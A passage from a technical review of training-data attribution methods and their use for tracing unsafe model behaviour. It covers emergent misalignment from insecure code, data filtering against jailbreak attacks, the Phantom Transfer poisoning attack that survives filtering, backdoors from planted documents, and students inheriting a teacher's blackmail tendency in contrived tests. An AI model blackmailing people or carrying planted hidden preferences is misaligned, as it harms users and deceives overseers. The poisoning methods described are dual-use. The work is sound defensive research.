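Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested whether gradients connect the insecure code to the harmful answers. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, computes gradients only for the last four blocks of layers in the network. It compresses each layer's gradient into a table of 32 by 32 numbers, then approximates the table by a single column $u_\ell$ times a single row $v_\ell$, which takes 64 numbers to store instead of 1,024. The similarity between a training example $z$ and a query $q$ is

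$$s(z,q)=\sum_\ell\big(u_\ell(z)\cdot u_\ell(q)\big)\big(v_\ell(z)\cdot v_\ell(q)\big),$$

which is the dot product of the two compressed gradients. Reddy and colleagues dropped the correction for curvature because they needed only a ranking. But curvature can change a ranking too, as it did for the rare point in the regression, so the case for the shortcut depends on how well it works in practice.

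They took a Qwen model and a Mistral model that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. Their queries were harmful answers that each model had given to questions unrelated to code. They then scored 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by their average similarity to these answers.

They measured the result by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every insecure example scores higher than every secure one. The AUC does not depend on how rare the insecure examples are, unlike the area under the precision-recall curve.

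| Model used for the gradients | AUC with its own family's harmful answers | AUC with the other family's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, after insecure-code training | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen, after insecure-code training | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral, before that training | 0.431 | 0.502 |
| Qwen, before that training | 0.552 | 0.535 |

The Mistral result is impressive because the code and the queries have almost nothing in common on the surface. The model had also written the queries itself, and in one of Jiao and colleagues' tests, using such queries had reduced the gradient ranking to chance. The Qwen result is much weaker. With Mistral's answers as queries, Qwen's gradients ranked the secure code above the insecure code in three-quarters of random pairs.

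The scores were close to chance before the insecure-code training, so a developer could not have used them to spot the problem in advance. The comparison is also easier than a real search, in which an investigator would have to separate the insecure code from other examples that the same model had trained on. Here, both fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, which may explain some of the separation. A model that has learned to write insecure code would assign secure code a low probability, so the gradient of a secure example may point back towards the original, better-behaved model. Reddy and colleagues did not retrain without the highest-scoring code, and they did not compare the gradients with a language model asked to look for security flaws.

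### Removing a fifth of a dataset

The researchers did retrain in their second experiment, which used Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. The queries were 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. They grouped these responses into clusters, scored every Tulu 3 example against the clusters, removed the highest-scoring 20 per cent (about 188,000), and named the remaining data SafeTulu. Calculating the gradients took only about an hour on eight graphics processors, partly because they used a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters.

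They fine-tuned four larger models on SafeTulu and on several alternatives. One left out a random fifth of Tulu 3, and another left out the fifth that a language-model judge rated least safe. A third used the gradient filter that He, Xia and Henderson introduced in 2024. The table shows how often an automated attack called GCG succeeded, averaged over three training runs. GCG searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model more likely to comply.

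| Fine-tuned model | All of Tulu 3 | Random fifth removed | Judge's fifth removed | Earlier gradient filter | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest attack rate for every model. The paper's headline reduction of up to 22 per cent is the relative fall for Qwen, from 47.7 to 37.0. The success rate of a second attack, which approaches a harmful subject gradually over a conversation, fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. The models' abilities in mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed about the same.

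This is the strongest evidence so far that a low-compute estimate can improve safety, because the researchers removed the data, retrained the model, and compared the result with random removal. Unlike many earlier tests, this one took gradients from a small model that the researchers had not fine-tuned on Tulu 3, so the low-loss penalty should have had less effect.

The ranking still had errors. The filter removed 39 per cent of the examples from WildJailbreak, one of Tulu 3's subsets, while the judge removed 33 per cent. The examples the filter removed included a plain refusal to help someone trade illegal pornography. Refusals had also ranked too highly in Jiao and colleagues' tests, and deleting them could make a model less safe.

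Other removals are harder to assess. In one mathematics subset, Python error messages were 1.7 times as common in the removed examples as in those kept. In another, the filter tended to remove word problems solved by simple arithmetic and keep those solved by setting up equations. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately. They call these patterns suggestive, because nobody has removed only the examples with error messages and retrained the model.

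### A hundred harmful benign examples

A filter that removes a fifth of the data can make many mistakes and still help. Suppose that 250 harmful examples are hidden in Tulu 3 and that the scores separate them from the rest with an AUC of 0.865. If the scores of the harmful examples and of the rest follow bell curves of equal width, the top fifth contains about 76 per cent of the harmful examples. Removing it would delete about 190 of them, along with 187,700 others. That might satisfy a developer, since about 60 harmful examples would remain and Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents. It would give little help to an investigator who wanted to read the harmful examples, who would still have to search about 188,000 examples to find 190 of them.

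Reddy and colleagues also varied how much data they removed before training Llama 3.2 1B. With 5 or 10 per cent removed, the attack rate was only 1.3 percentage points lower with the gradient filter than with the judge, a difference within the noise. With 20 per cent removed, the gradient filter was clearly better, with an attack rate of 30.3 per cent compared with 39.0 per cent for the judge. With 40 per cent removed, both filters did worse than no filtering. The gradient filter's clear advantage may not have appeared until 20 per cent because the harm was spread over a large part of the dataset, or because an inaccurate ranking scattered the most harmful examples through its top fifth. Either way, the experiment does not show that the method can isolate a few documents.

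He, Xia and Henderson's earlier work bears more directly on small sets. They scored each harmless example by

$$g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}-g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}},$$

where $g(z)$ is the example's gradient, $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient of harmful answers, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the average gradient of refusals of the same requests. The subtraction should cancel much of what the two kinds of answer share, such as the subject of the request. They used only the first ten tokens of each response.

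Reddy and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 100 examples selected this way raised the attack success rate to over 70 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for 100 random examples. None of the selected examples contained harmful content, and many were lists or mathematics questions. The ranking was therefore accurate enough at the top to find a small set with a large effect.

But the test measured only whether the selected examples could cause harm when a model trained on nothing else. In a full dataset, other examples could strengthen or weaken their effect, as Clarke and colleagues found with poisoned data. Thousands of examples may also work equally well, and a method needs to find only 100 of them. Tracing a particular harmful document is harder because the method must find that exact document. Reddy and colleagues used their own version of this score to remove a fifth of Tulu 3, which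 lowered Llama 3.2 1B's attack rate by less than 3 percentage points and slightly raised Olmo's.

### Measuring the trait instead of the answer

Measuring the trait itself might work better than measuring the loss, which also reflects an answer's subject and wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to improve attribution and reduce the computation it needs.

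If $h(q,\theta)$ is the model's internal representation of a query and its answer, and $v$ is a direction in that representation associated with the trait, the behaviour to be traced can be

$$f(q,\theta)=v^\top h(q,\theta).$$

This function can replace the loss in an influence function. The result estimates how training examples affect the strength with which the model represents the trait, so details of the answer matter less. The method depends on having a direction that captures the trait rather than, for example, the style people usually express it in.

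A simpler approach skips the gradients and asks whether a training document itself lies in the trait's direction. Rosser, Lee and colleagues, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had a language model write some responses that showed a behaviour and some that did not. They then trained a logistic regression, called a probe, to tell the two apart from another model's representations of them. With $\hat w$ as the probe's direction, the score of a training document $x$ is

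$$s(x)=\hat w^\top(h(x)-\mu),$$

where $h(x)$ is the document's average representation and $\mu$ is the average over all the documents. This score does not estimate what would happen without the document. It relies on the assumption that documents showing a trait are also the ones that teach it.

They compared methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model.

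| Ranking used | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in representations during training | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC did only 1.8 percentage points better than random, which is roughly one standard error with about 800 answers per model. The method based on representation shifts removed slightly fewer financial examples than EK-FAC but halved the rate of misaligned answers. It may have found more influential examples, although differences between training runs could explain part of the gap.

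The judge did best because a reader can recognize bad financial advice. Half the data were harmful, and removing half was enough to take out nearly all the harmful examples, so the test provides little evidence about rare ones. It does show that a compute-heavy influence estimate can do worse than reading the data when the cause is visible there. Computing the EK-FAC scores for a separate dataset of 25,000 examples took two hours on eight processors.

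According to Reddy and colleagues' summary, Vetter and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier sources of emergent misalignment, in pretraining documents connected with the persona features. Text structured as instructions and responses, or phrased like a model's own output, seemed to help carry those features into misaligned behaviour. The cause may therefore be a property of many documents that a reader would not consider harmful.

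### Behaviours that survive filtering

Rosser, Lee and colleagues also studied seven behaviours that OLMo 3, an open language model, showed after fine-tuning on 25,000 ordinary examples. These included using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10 or 25 per cent of examples that each method ranked highest, then retrained the model. For most behaviours, none of the methods reduced the behaviour much more than removing examples at random did.

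Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", so it is surprising that removing 10 per cent of the data did not make the model say it less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data also did not reduce bold text. Fine-tuning only on coding problems still produced many of the behaviours, though some were weaker.

The researchers suspect that OLMo had already learned these habits as part of an assistant's character, and that almost any fine-tuning on helpful answers brings out that character. Refusal was an exception. Filtering reduced it, training only on code did not produce it, and adding the highest-ranked quarter of the data to the coding examples restored it. Attribution seems to work better when particular examples teach a behaviour than when many different examples can elicit it.

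Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* describes a similar limitation, where removing a few examples has no effect if any large enough subset of the data produces the behaviour.

The researchers tried replacing examples instead. They fine-tuned a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts with responses from another Gemini model. The fine-tuned model picked up the other model's tendencies to doubt that the year was 2026 and to blackmail someone in a contrived test. When they replaced the responses to the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date with another source's responses, the confusion about dates disappeared. Replacing the responses to 540 prompts involving roleplay stopped the blackmail. Deleting either set of prompts had almost no effect.

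*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) repeated the blackmail experiment with openly available models. Training on a blackmail-prone model's responses to 20,000 prompts raised another model's blackmail rate from about 5 to 26 per cent. Deleting 844 roleplay examples left the rate at 26 per cent, but replacing the responses in those examples with ones from a model that rarely blackmailed lowered it to 9 per cent.

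A method can therefore identify an important set of examples and still appear to fail in a removal test. Replacement has a different drawback, because it adds good data as well as removing bad data. In Conmy's experiment on Chinese censorship, the student model denied about 35 per cent of documented facts even after a filter had removed the only four responses flagged as sensitive. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers reduced the rate to about 5 per cent, but did not identify the ordinary responses that had transmitted the behaviour.

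### Phantom Transfer

Researchers can study such hidden transmission more precisely by planting the trait themselves. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it respond concisely to ordinary instructions. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, or that a language-model judge rated as showing any favour towards it. In a typical surviving example, the instruction was to explain an API and the answer was "A software intermediary." They then fine-tuned "student" models on the remaining answers.

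The students came to prefer the target in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target, but the strength of the preference varied. In one set of tests, Qwen3-14B named the target as its favourite in 96 per cent of answers when the target was Reagan and in 12 per cent when it was Catholicism. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the hidden instruction never named either as their favourite in those tests.

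It is hard to tell from a single example which preference, if any, shaped it. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of four targets, if any, had shaped an answer. It was right about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among the five options. The preference also survived when another model rewrote every answer. Before the rewriting, the text still contained some clues, including British terms such as "bin liners", which the other model changed to "trash bags". Conmy suggests that the filters might miss indirect associations, such as those between London and rain.

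The attack survived all 11 defences applied to the dataset, but those that deleted examples had almost no chance of working. Every answer in the dataset was poisoned, except where the researchers said otherwise, so deleting some left a smaller dataset that was still entirely poisoned. Deletion could still have weakened the attack if its success depended on the number of poisoned examples, but it depended on their share. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers and 3,000 clean ones was as effective as one with 4,000 and 6,000, which is also 40% poisoned. Souly and colleagues had found that the success of their backdoors depended on the number of poisoned examples instead.

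The one-parameter model from the beginning illustrates the problem. Suppose answer $i$ pushes the student's preference towards a value $x_i$, and training settles on the mean $m$ of $n$ such values. Removing one answer changes the preference by $(m-x_i)/(n-1)$. These changes sum to zero over all the answers because deviations from a mean cancel. If every $x_i$ is close to 1, the data cause the whole preference, yet the average leave-one-out effect is zero. Replacing $k$ of the answers with neutral ones, whose value is 0, lowers the preference by about $k/n$.

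This is a specification mismatch. An influence function can instead estimate the effect of replacing a poisoned answer $z_i$ with a clean answer $z_i'$ to the same prompt:

$$\frac1n\,\nabla f(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\big[\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)-\nabla L(z_i',\hat\theta)\big].$$

The subtraction cancels gradient components that the two answers share, much as He, Xia and Henderson's score cancels components that harmful answers share with refusals. An investigator needs a source of clean answers to use this subtraction, and the first-order approximation may still be inaccurate if the replacement changes the model a lot.

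In *GhostBusters* (2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested attribution on Phantom Transfer's poisoned and clean datasets. They argue that language-model judges can work well when a behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that attribution is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across a dataset. Their method, GradDiff, identifies the planted trait without supervision.

Identifying the trait is easier than deciding which answers carry it, because weak evidence from many answers adds up. If poisoning shifts a score by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the score is nearly useless for judging one answer, but the average score of 5,000 independent answers shifts by about seven standard errors.

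## How influence estimates could be tested on rare examples

Researchers usually compare attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues used to test TRAK. A method can score well and still fail on the rare examples that a safety investigator needs to find.

### What the usual score misses

To compute the LDS for a query $q$, researchers draw many random subsets $S$ of the training data, each usually containing half of it. They train several models on each subset and average the outputs on the query to get $F_q(S)$. The attribution method supplies a prediction $G_q(S)$, normally the sum of the scores of the examples in $S$. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two across subsets:

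$$\mathrm{LDS}(q)=\mathrm{corr}_S\big(\mathrm{rank}\,G_q(S),\ \mathrm{rank}\,F_q(S)\big).$$

Published figures average this over many queries.

The LDS shares a weakness with datamodels because both rely on random subsets. If a corpus contains 250 planted documents, a random half keeps between 109 and 141 of them in 95 per cent of draws and practically never leaves out all of them. The test therefore almost never includes a model trained without the planted documents, which an investigator needs for comparison.

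The number of planted documents varies a little between subsets. If their effects add up, the standard deviation of their combined effect across subsets is only 3 per cent of the total effect. For a single document with the same total effect, it would be 50 per cent, because half of the subsets would not contain the document. A threshold like the one for Souly and colleagues' backdoor could make the group easier to detect. But if an attacker planted 500 documents, nearly every random half would keep between 228 and 272 of them, and most of the retrained models would probably have the backdoor.

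Averaging over queries can also hide failures, as noted for TRAK. If a method scores 0.50 on ordinary queries and zero on the 1 per cent that depend on a rare example, its average falls by only 0.005, to 0.495. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, quote a published score with an uncertainty of 0.015, three times that drop.

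Training noise also lowers the score of even a perfect method. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the output between training runs on the same subset, divided by the variance of the average output between subsets. With $R$ models per subset, ordinary (Pearson) correlation falls to

$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

Vary and colleagues found a median $\lambda$ of 3.43 for a small image network on CIFAR-10. At that noise level, a perfect method would score 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with the usual five. They estimated the noise from as few as two models per subset and corrected for it, which reproduced the five-model score with two to five times fewer training runs. They tested this on 12,000 CIFAR-10 networks and on 8,000 fine-tuned copies each of BERT and GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters.

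The correction reduces the compute needed for the LDS but does not remove its blind spot. It also assumes that predictions and outputs follow a joint bell curve, which lets it convert between types of correlation. This assumption was a good approximation on average in the paper's tests, but a query that depends on one memorized example would violate it, because the outputs would fall into two clusters depending on whether the model saw that example.

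### How many models, and how many false alarms

Retraining with and without a suspect document avoids the blind spot, but can require a huge number of models. Suppose that each retrained model either shows a behaviour or does not, with probability $p_1$ when the document is present and $p_2$ when it is absent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference $\delta=p_1-p_2$ at the 5 per cent significance level, each side of the comparison needs about

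$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{\delta^2}\le\frac{3.9}{\delta^2}$$

models. That is up to 16 models per side for a change of 50 percentage points, 390 for 10 points and 39,000 for 1 point. Sampling more answers from each model helps only a little if most of the noise comes from differences between training runs.

This calculation shows that large effects are easier to detect, so whole groups of documents are easier to test than single documents. Removing all 250 planted documents might change the behaviour by 90 points, which would be easy to detect with 16 models per side. Removing just one might change it by much less than a point.

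In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that leave-one-out comparisons are "not broken, just noisy", because a low correlation with one retrained model can reflect randomness in training rather than an error in the estimate. This is a fair defence of the estimate, but an investigator still can't confirm the effect of leaving out one example with a reasonable amount of compute.

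In a large corpus, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones. Suppose that 250 of a million documents are poisoned, and that a detector catches half of them while flagging 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 125 poisoned documents and about 50,000 clean ones, so only about 0.25 per cent of the flagged documents are poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.0125 per cent.

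By conventional measures, this is a good detector. If the scores of poisoned and clean documents follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC is 0.88, slightly better than the 0.865 that Reddy and colleagues reported for insecure code with Mistral. Reading from the top of the ranking is much more efficient than reading flagged documents at random. Under the same assumption, the top 260 documents would include about eight poisoned ones, which might be enough for a reader to notice a shared trigger and find the rest with a text search. Neither the AUC nor the LDS measures how many planted documents an investigator finds after reading a fixed number, so a test should report it.

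### Removing a whole group

The most direct way to test an influence estimate is to remove the suspected group of examples, retrain several times, and compare the results with models trained on the full data. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for facts, but with only one run per filtered corpus. The measured difference includes every interaction within the group and requires no assumptions about gradients or convergence. It is exact apart from sampling error, but each new group requires a new set of models.

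*GUDA*, a method for image generators, replaces this retraining with unlearning. It briefly trains the finished model further to estimate the effect of removing a group. This takes much less computation, but it could understate the effect of a memorized group, as could other comparisons that continue from trained parameters. Researchers would need to check its estimates for rare groups against full retraining before using it as a reference.

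### MAGIC and the limits of an exact derivative

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) remove most of the usual approximations from influence estimation and keep only the linear extrapolation. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the same data always produce the same model. This lets them estimate how one specific model would have turned out with different data, rather than how a training procedure behaves on average, without retraining noise in the comparison.

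Each example $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the example is absent. The final model comes from a long chain of updates, each depending on the weights of the examples in its batch. MAGIC starts from the query's gradient at the end of training and works back through the chain, adding up how much each weight affected the result at each step. This gives the exact derivative of the query's output with respect to every weight, including the effect of the optimiser. Storing the whole run would take too much memory, so the REPLAY algorithm saves a few states and recomputes the rest.

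Ilyas and Engstrom then removed random sets of training examples and compared the predicted losses with those of models retrained without them. With 1 per cent of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a small image network on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that was fine-tuned by training a small set of added parameters. Existing methods reached about 0.25 on the image network and did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes in loss nearly correctly.

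The estimates became less accurate when up to 20 per cent of the training data was removed. The proposed explanation is curvature. A derivative describes the response to a tiny change in the training examples' weights, but removing examples reduces their weights to zero, and the response may not stay linear over that larger change.

The rare point in the worked regression is an extreme case. If its weight is $w$, it contributes $w/(w+0.01)$ to the query's prediction. The table compares this contribution with a straight line drawn from the exact derivative at full weight.

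| Weight of the rare point | Actual prediction | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.981 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.980 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.980 |

Halving the point's weight changes almost nothing, because half the weight is still enough to overcome the weak penalty. Nearly all the loss comes when the last tenth of the weight is removed. The exact derivative is 0.0098, the same as the influence function's estimate for this point, so more accurate differentiation can't fix this error.

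The accuracy of the derivative as an estimate of removal depends heavily on how long the model trains on the point. Suppose the coefficient for the rare feature starts at zero, there is no penalty, and each visit to the point closes half of the remaining gap to a target of 1. After one visit, the coefficient is 0.5 and changes linearly with the point's weight, so the derivative gives the exact effect of removal. After ten visits, removing the point would lower the coefficient from 0.999 to zero, but the derivative is only 0.0098.

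An exact derivative may therefore work much better for a unique document seen once in pretraining than for an example that a model has memorized over many passes. But ten copies seen once each produce the same figures as one copy seen ten times. Each copy's derivative exactly matches the effect of removing that copy alone, but the ten derivatives add up to only 0.0098, while the effect of removing all ten copies is 0.999.

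The near-perfect scores are weak evidence about such cases. When researchers remove a random 1 per cent of the data, a given document is missing from only about one subset in a hundred, and a group of 250 typically loses two or three members. The test therefore mostly covers small changes spread over ordinary examples, where a linear approximation works well. Removing planted groups of increasing size would show at what point the approximation fails.

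For each query, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single CIFAR-10 query took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower, though their running time hardly grows with the number of queries. MAGIC also works only if training responds smoothly to the weights, and many standard training procedures don't. Ilyas and Engstrom's simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then cannot measure the effect of data used in those steps.

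In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed when there are many queries. One backward pass can measure influence scores for any weighted combination of queries, so they measure a few well-chosen combinations and estimate each query's scores from those. They tested this on the same kind of image network and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

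The saving depends on queries sharing patterns of influence. If $Y_q$ is the full list of scores for query $q$ and $\Pi$ projects it onto the measured patterns, the query's LDS is roughly

$$\frac{\|Y_q\Pi\|}{\|Y_q\|}.$$

A query whose sources have nothing in common with those of other queries could score close to zero while the average stayed high. An investigator with one unusual harmful answer should run a separate backward pass for it.

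### Following an example through training

Other reference methods, such as approximate unrolling, which summarises the training run in segments, try to describe the run with less computation. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), scoring all the segments takes the computation of EK-FAC influence functions multiplied by the number of saved checkpoints, while a lighter version multiplies it only by the number of segments.

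Approximate unrolling suits models trained in several stages, where an investigator may want to know whether a pretraining document still matters after fine-tuning. If a later stage has average step size $\eta$, $K$ steps and curvature $\sigma$ in some direction, the model keeps about $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$ of what it had learned in that direction. Knowledge therefore fades most where the later data constrain the model strongly, and a rare pretraining document could keep its effect if the fine-tuning data never touch its subject. Like MAGIC, however, approximate unrolling can't capture the last steep part of the curve in the table.

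The moment at which a model sees a document also matters. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, define the effect of removing a document from the particular step $t$ at which the model sees it, leaving the rest of the run as it was. To first order, the query's loss changes by

$$\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

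where $H_k$ is the curvature of the loss on batch $k$. The product describes how later batches overwrite what the model learned from the document.

Unlike an ordinary influence function, this formula can give identical documents different scores depending on where they occur in training. In Wang and colleagues' example, an early document on quantum computing loses more of its influence the more similar documents follow it, because the model learns the same things from them. Similarly, a lone planted document would keep its influence, while early members of a large planted group could appear unimportant.

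Wang and colleagues compute the scores backwards from the end of training and store a compressed record for each document, so later queries are fast to score. They used Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, and 1 per cent of a large public corpus. Average influence was briefly high at the start, low for most of the run, and rose again towards the end. Influence can also change sign when a model reaches a new stage of learning, so a document that helps at one stage may hinder at another. Planting every document at the same point in training would hide these differences.

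Distributional attribution addresses a further gap in the LDS, which uses only the average over training runs. Suppose that when a group of documents is included in the training data, half of all runs produce a model that always gives a harmful answer and half produce one that never does. Without the documents, every run produces a model that gives the answer half the time. The average is the same in both cases, but a developer would care about the difference in how individual models behave.

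Mlodozeniec and colleagues take the models from several training runs, shift each one by its estimated response to removing training data, and compare the outputs before and after the shift. In a small regression, removing the point that most affected the distribution of outputs shifted the average only modestly but made the trained models disagree far more. A different point had the largest effect on the average. They also found handwritten digits whose removal changed the variance with little effect on the average, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes. The method could identify examples that make a behaviour erratic, but it still relies on a linear approximation of how each model changes, and the tests used only small networks.

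### Ensembles with parts that can be switched off

In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) introduce a way to remove a training example exactly without retraining. They train several components of a generator independently, each on a different part of the data, and average the components' predictions. To remove an example, they switch off every component trained on it.

It is hard to do this without also removing other examples. Each example gets a code of ones and zeros, in which the ones mark the components trained on it, and every code has the same number of ones. With four components and two ones per code, there are six possible codes. If an example has the code 1100, switching off the first two components removes it. Every other example has a one in the third or fourth place, so at least one remaining component was trained on it.

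The number of possible codes grows very fast with the number of components. Twenty components with ten ones per code are enough for 184,756 examples, and 33 components with 16 ones per code are enough for a billion. Training 20 components on half the data each takes about as much computation as ten full training runs, whereas leaving out each example in turn would take one run per example.

The removal is exact for the ensemble, which differs from a single model trained on all the data. Switching off half the components also weakens the contribution of many other examples. More importantly for poisoned data, removing two examples usually means switching off more than half the components, and removing 250 with different codes would almost certainly mean switching off all of them. The method can remove a group only if its members were given the same code before training, so it can't help an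 investigator who discovers the group afterwards.

*Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, published by Dai and Gifford of MIT in August 2026, used these ensembles to study how influence changes with the amount of data. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. For each generated image, Dai and Gifford kept the noise and any prompt fixed and regenerated it, leaving out one unit of training data at a time. A unit was a single image, all the pictures of one person, or all the works of one artist. They called the largest change in the image the counterfactual radius.

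Across 24 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the average radius fell as the training set grew. It fell for single images, people and artists, and with four measures of difference between images. It also fell when the data was always divided into 96 units, so the shrinking share of each unit can't be the whole explanation. A further test used 1,282 ordinary models trained on handwritten digits to check that switching off components had not created the effect. For sets of 256 and 1,024 images, these included one model for each image left out, and the average radius was again smaller for the larger set.

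In a test with black-and-white digits, where two images could be exactly identical, 14 of 3,731 generated digits stayed exactly the same whichever unit of training data the researchers left out. Similarity also became a worse guide to influence as the training data grew. The researchers credited each generated image to the most similar training image, then removed that image or its creator's work. With more data, the new output more often still resembled the removed image most, so that image had not caused the resemblance.

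Dai and Gifford conclude that tracing outputs to individual images, people or artists is practically impossible for current diffusion models. Their evidence supports this well for typical outputs, but less well for rare ones. They calculated the average radius from 25 to 100 generated images per ensemble. They also cite evidence that large image generators produce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs, so a sample of 100 would almost never include one. They acknowledge that these near-copies may still be attributable.

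Dai and Gifford suspect that influence fades because large datasets contain many examples of the same features. If so, the influence of examples that plant a behaviour found nowhere else in the corpus may not fade in the same way. Souly and colleagues' result gives some support to this, since 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour at every model size tested. Dai and Gifford did not test groups of examples like these, and their diffusion models are very different from language models.

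The table compares the references. The figures for retraining come from experiments described in earlier sections.

| Reference | Accuracy | Computation | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group removal with several seeds | Exact apart from sampling error | One training run per seed, for each group | Fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters |
| MAGIC | LDS of 0.96–0.97 for random 1% removals | Three to five training runs per query | Gemma-2B, partly fine-tuned |
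| Approximate unrolling | Unrolling usually beats influence functions, according to Mlodozeniec and colleagues | EK-FAC's cost times the number of checkpoints | GPT-2 small |
| Distributional attribution | Retraining confirmed predicted changes in variance | Several training runs, plus one estimate for each | Small digit classifier |
| Removal from one training step | First-order, with a bound on the error under certain assumptions | A backward pass over stored gradients | Pythia-410M |
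| Switchable ensemble | Exact for the ensemble and one unit | Number of components grows with the logarithm of the number of units | 162,770 images |

Only the first row measures how an ordinary model changes when an arbitrary group of examples is removed from its training data. Researchers could use the other rows to choose which groups to remove or to study how an estimate goes wrong, but agreement with them would not prove that a method finds rare examples.

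### When influential examples do no better than random ones

Even the results of removing groups of examples can be hard to interpret. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC influence functions to rank fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on whether a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They deleted the top or bottom 2.5 per cent of the ranking, or doubled its weight, then retrained with the data in the same order. The effects were weak and inconsistent, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and were not reliably better than those of changing random examples. Other weights did not produce the expected pattern either.

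They then kept the prompts of the selected examples and rewrote the responses. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses were refusals, and less often when they were attempts to answer. Both changes were much larger than those from rewriting random examples. The next table shows a similar test of safety refusals on OLMo2-7B. The selected examples have the highest estimated influence in favour of refusing, and higher scores mean safer behaviour on two sets of harmful requests.

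| Change to the data | WildJailbreak, selected | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Delete the examples | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

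Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal did slightly less damage than deleting random ones. Rewriting them to encourage refusal helped more than rewriting random ones, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions find good places to intervene, even when deletion fails to show it. But rewriting responses adds new information to the data, so its success does not show that the original responses had produced the behaviour. It shows that the selected prompts are good places to train a behaviour. Deletion may have failed because other examples could produce the same refusals or because the estimates were wrong, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The selected examples also made up 2.5 per cent of the data, so they were not rare.

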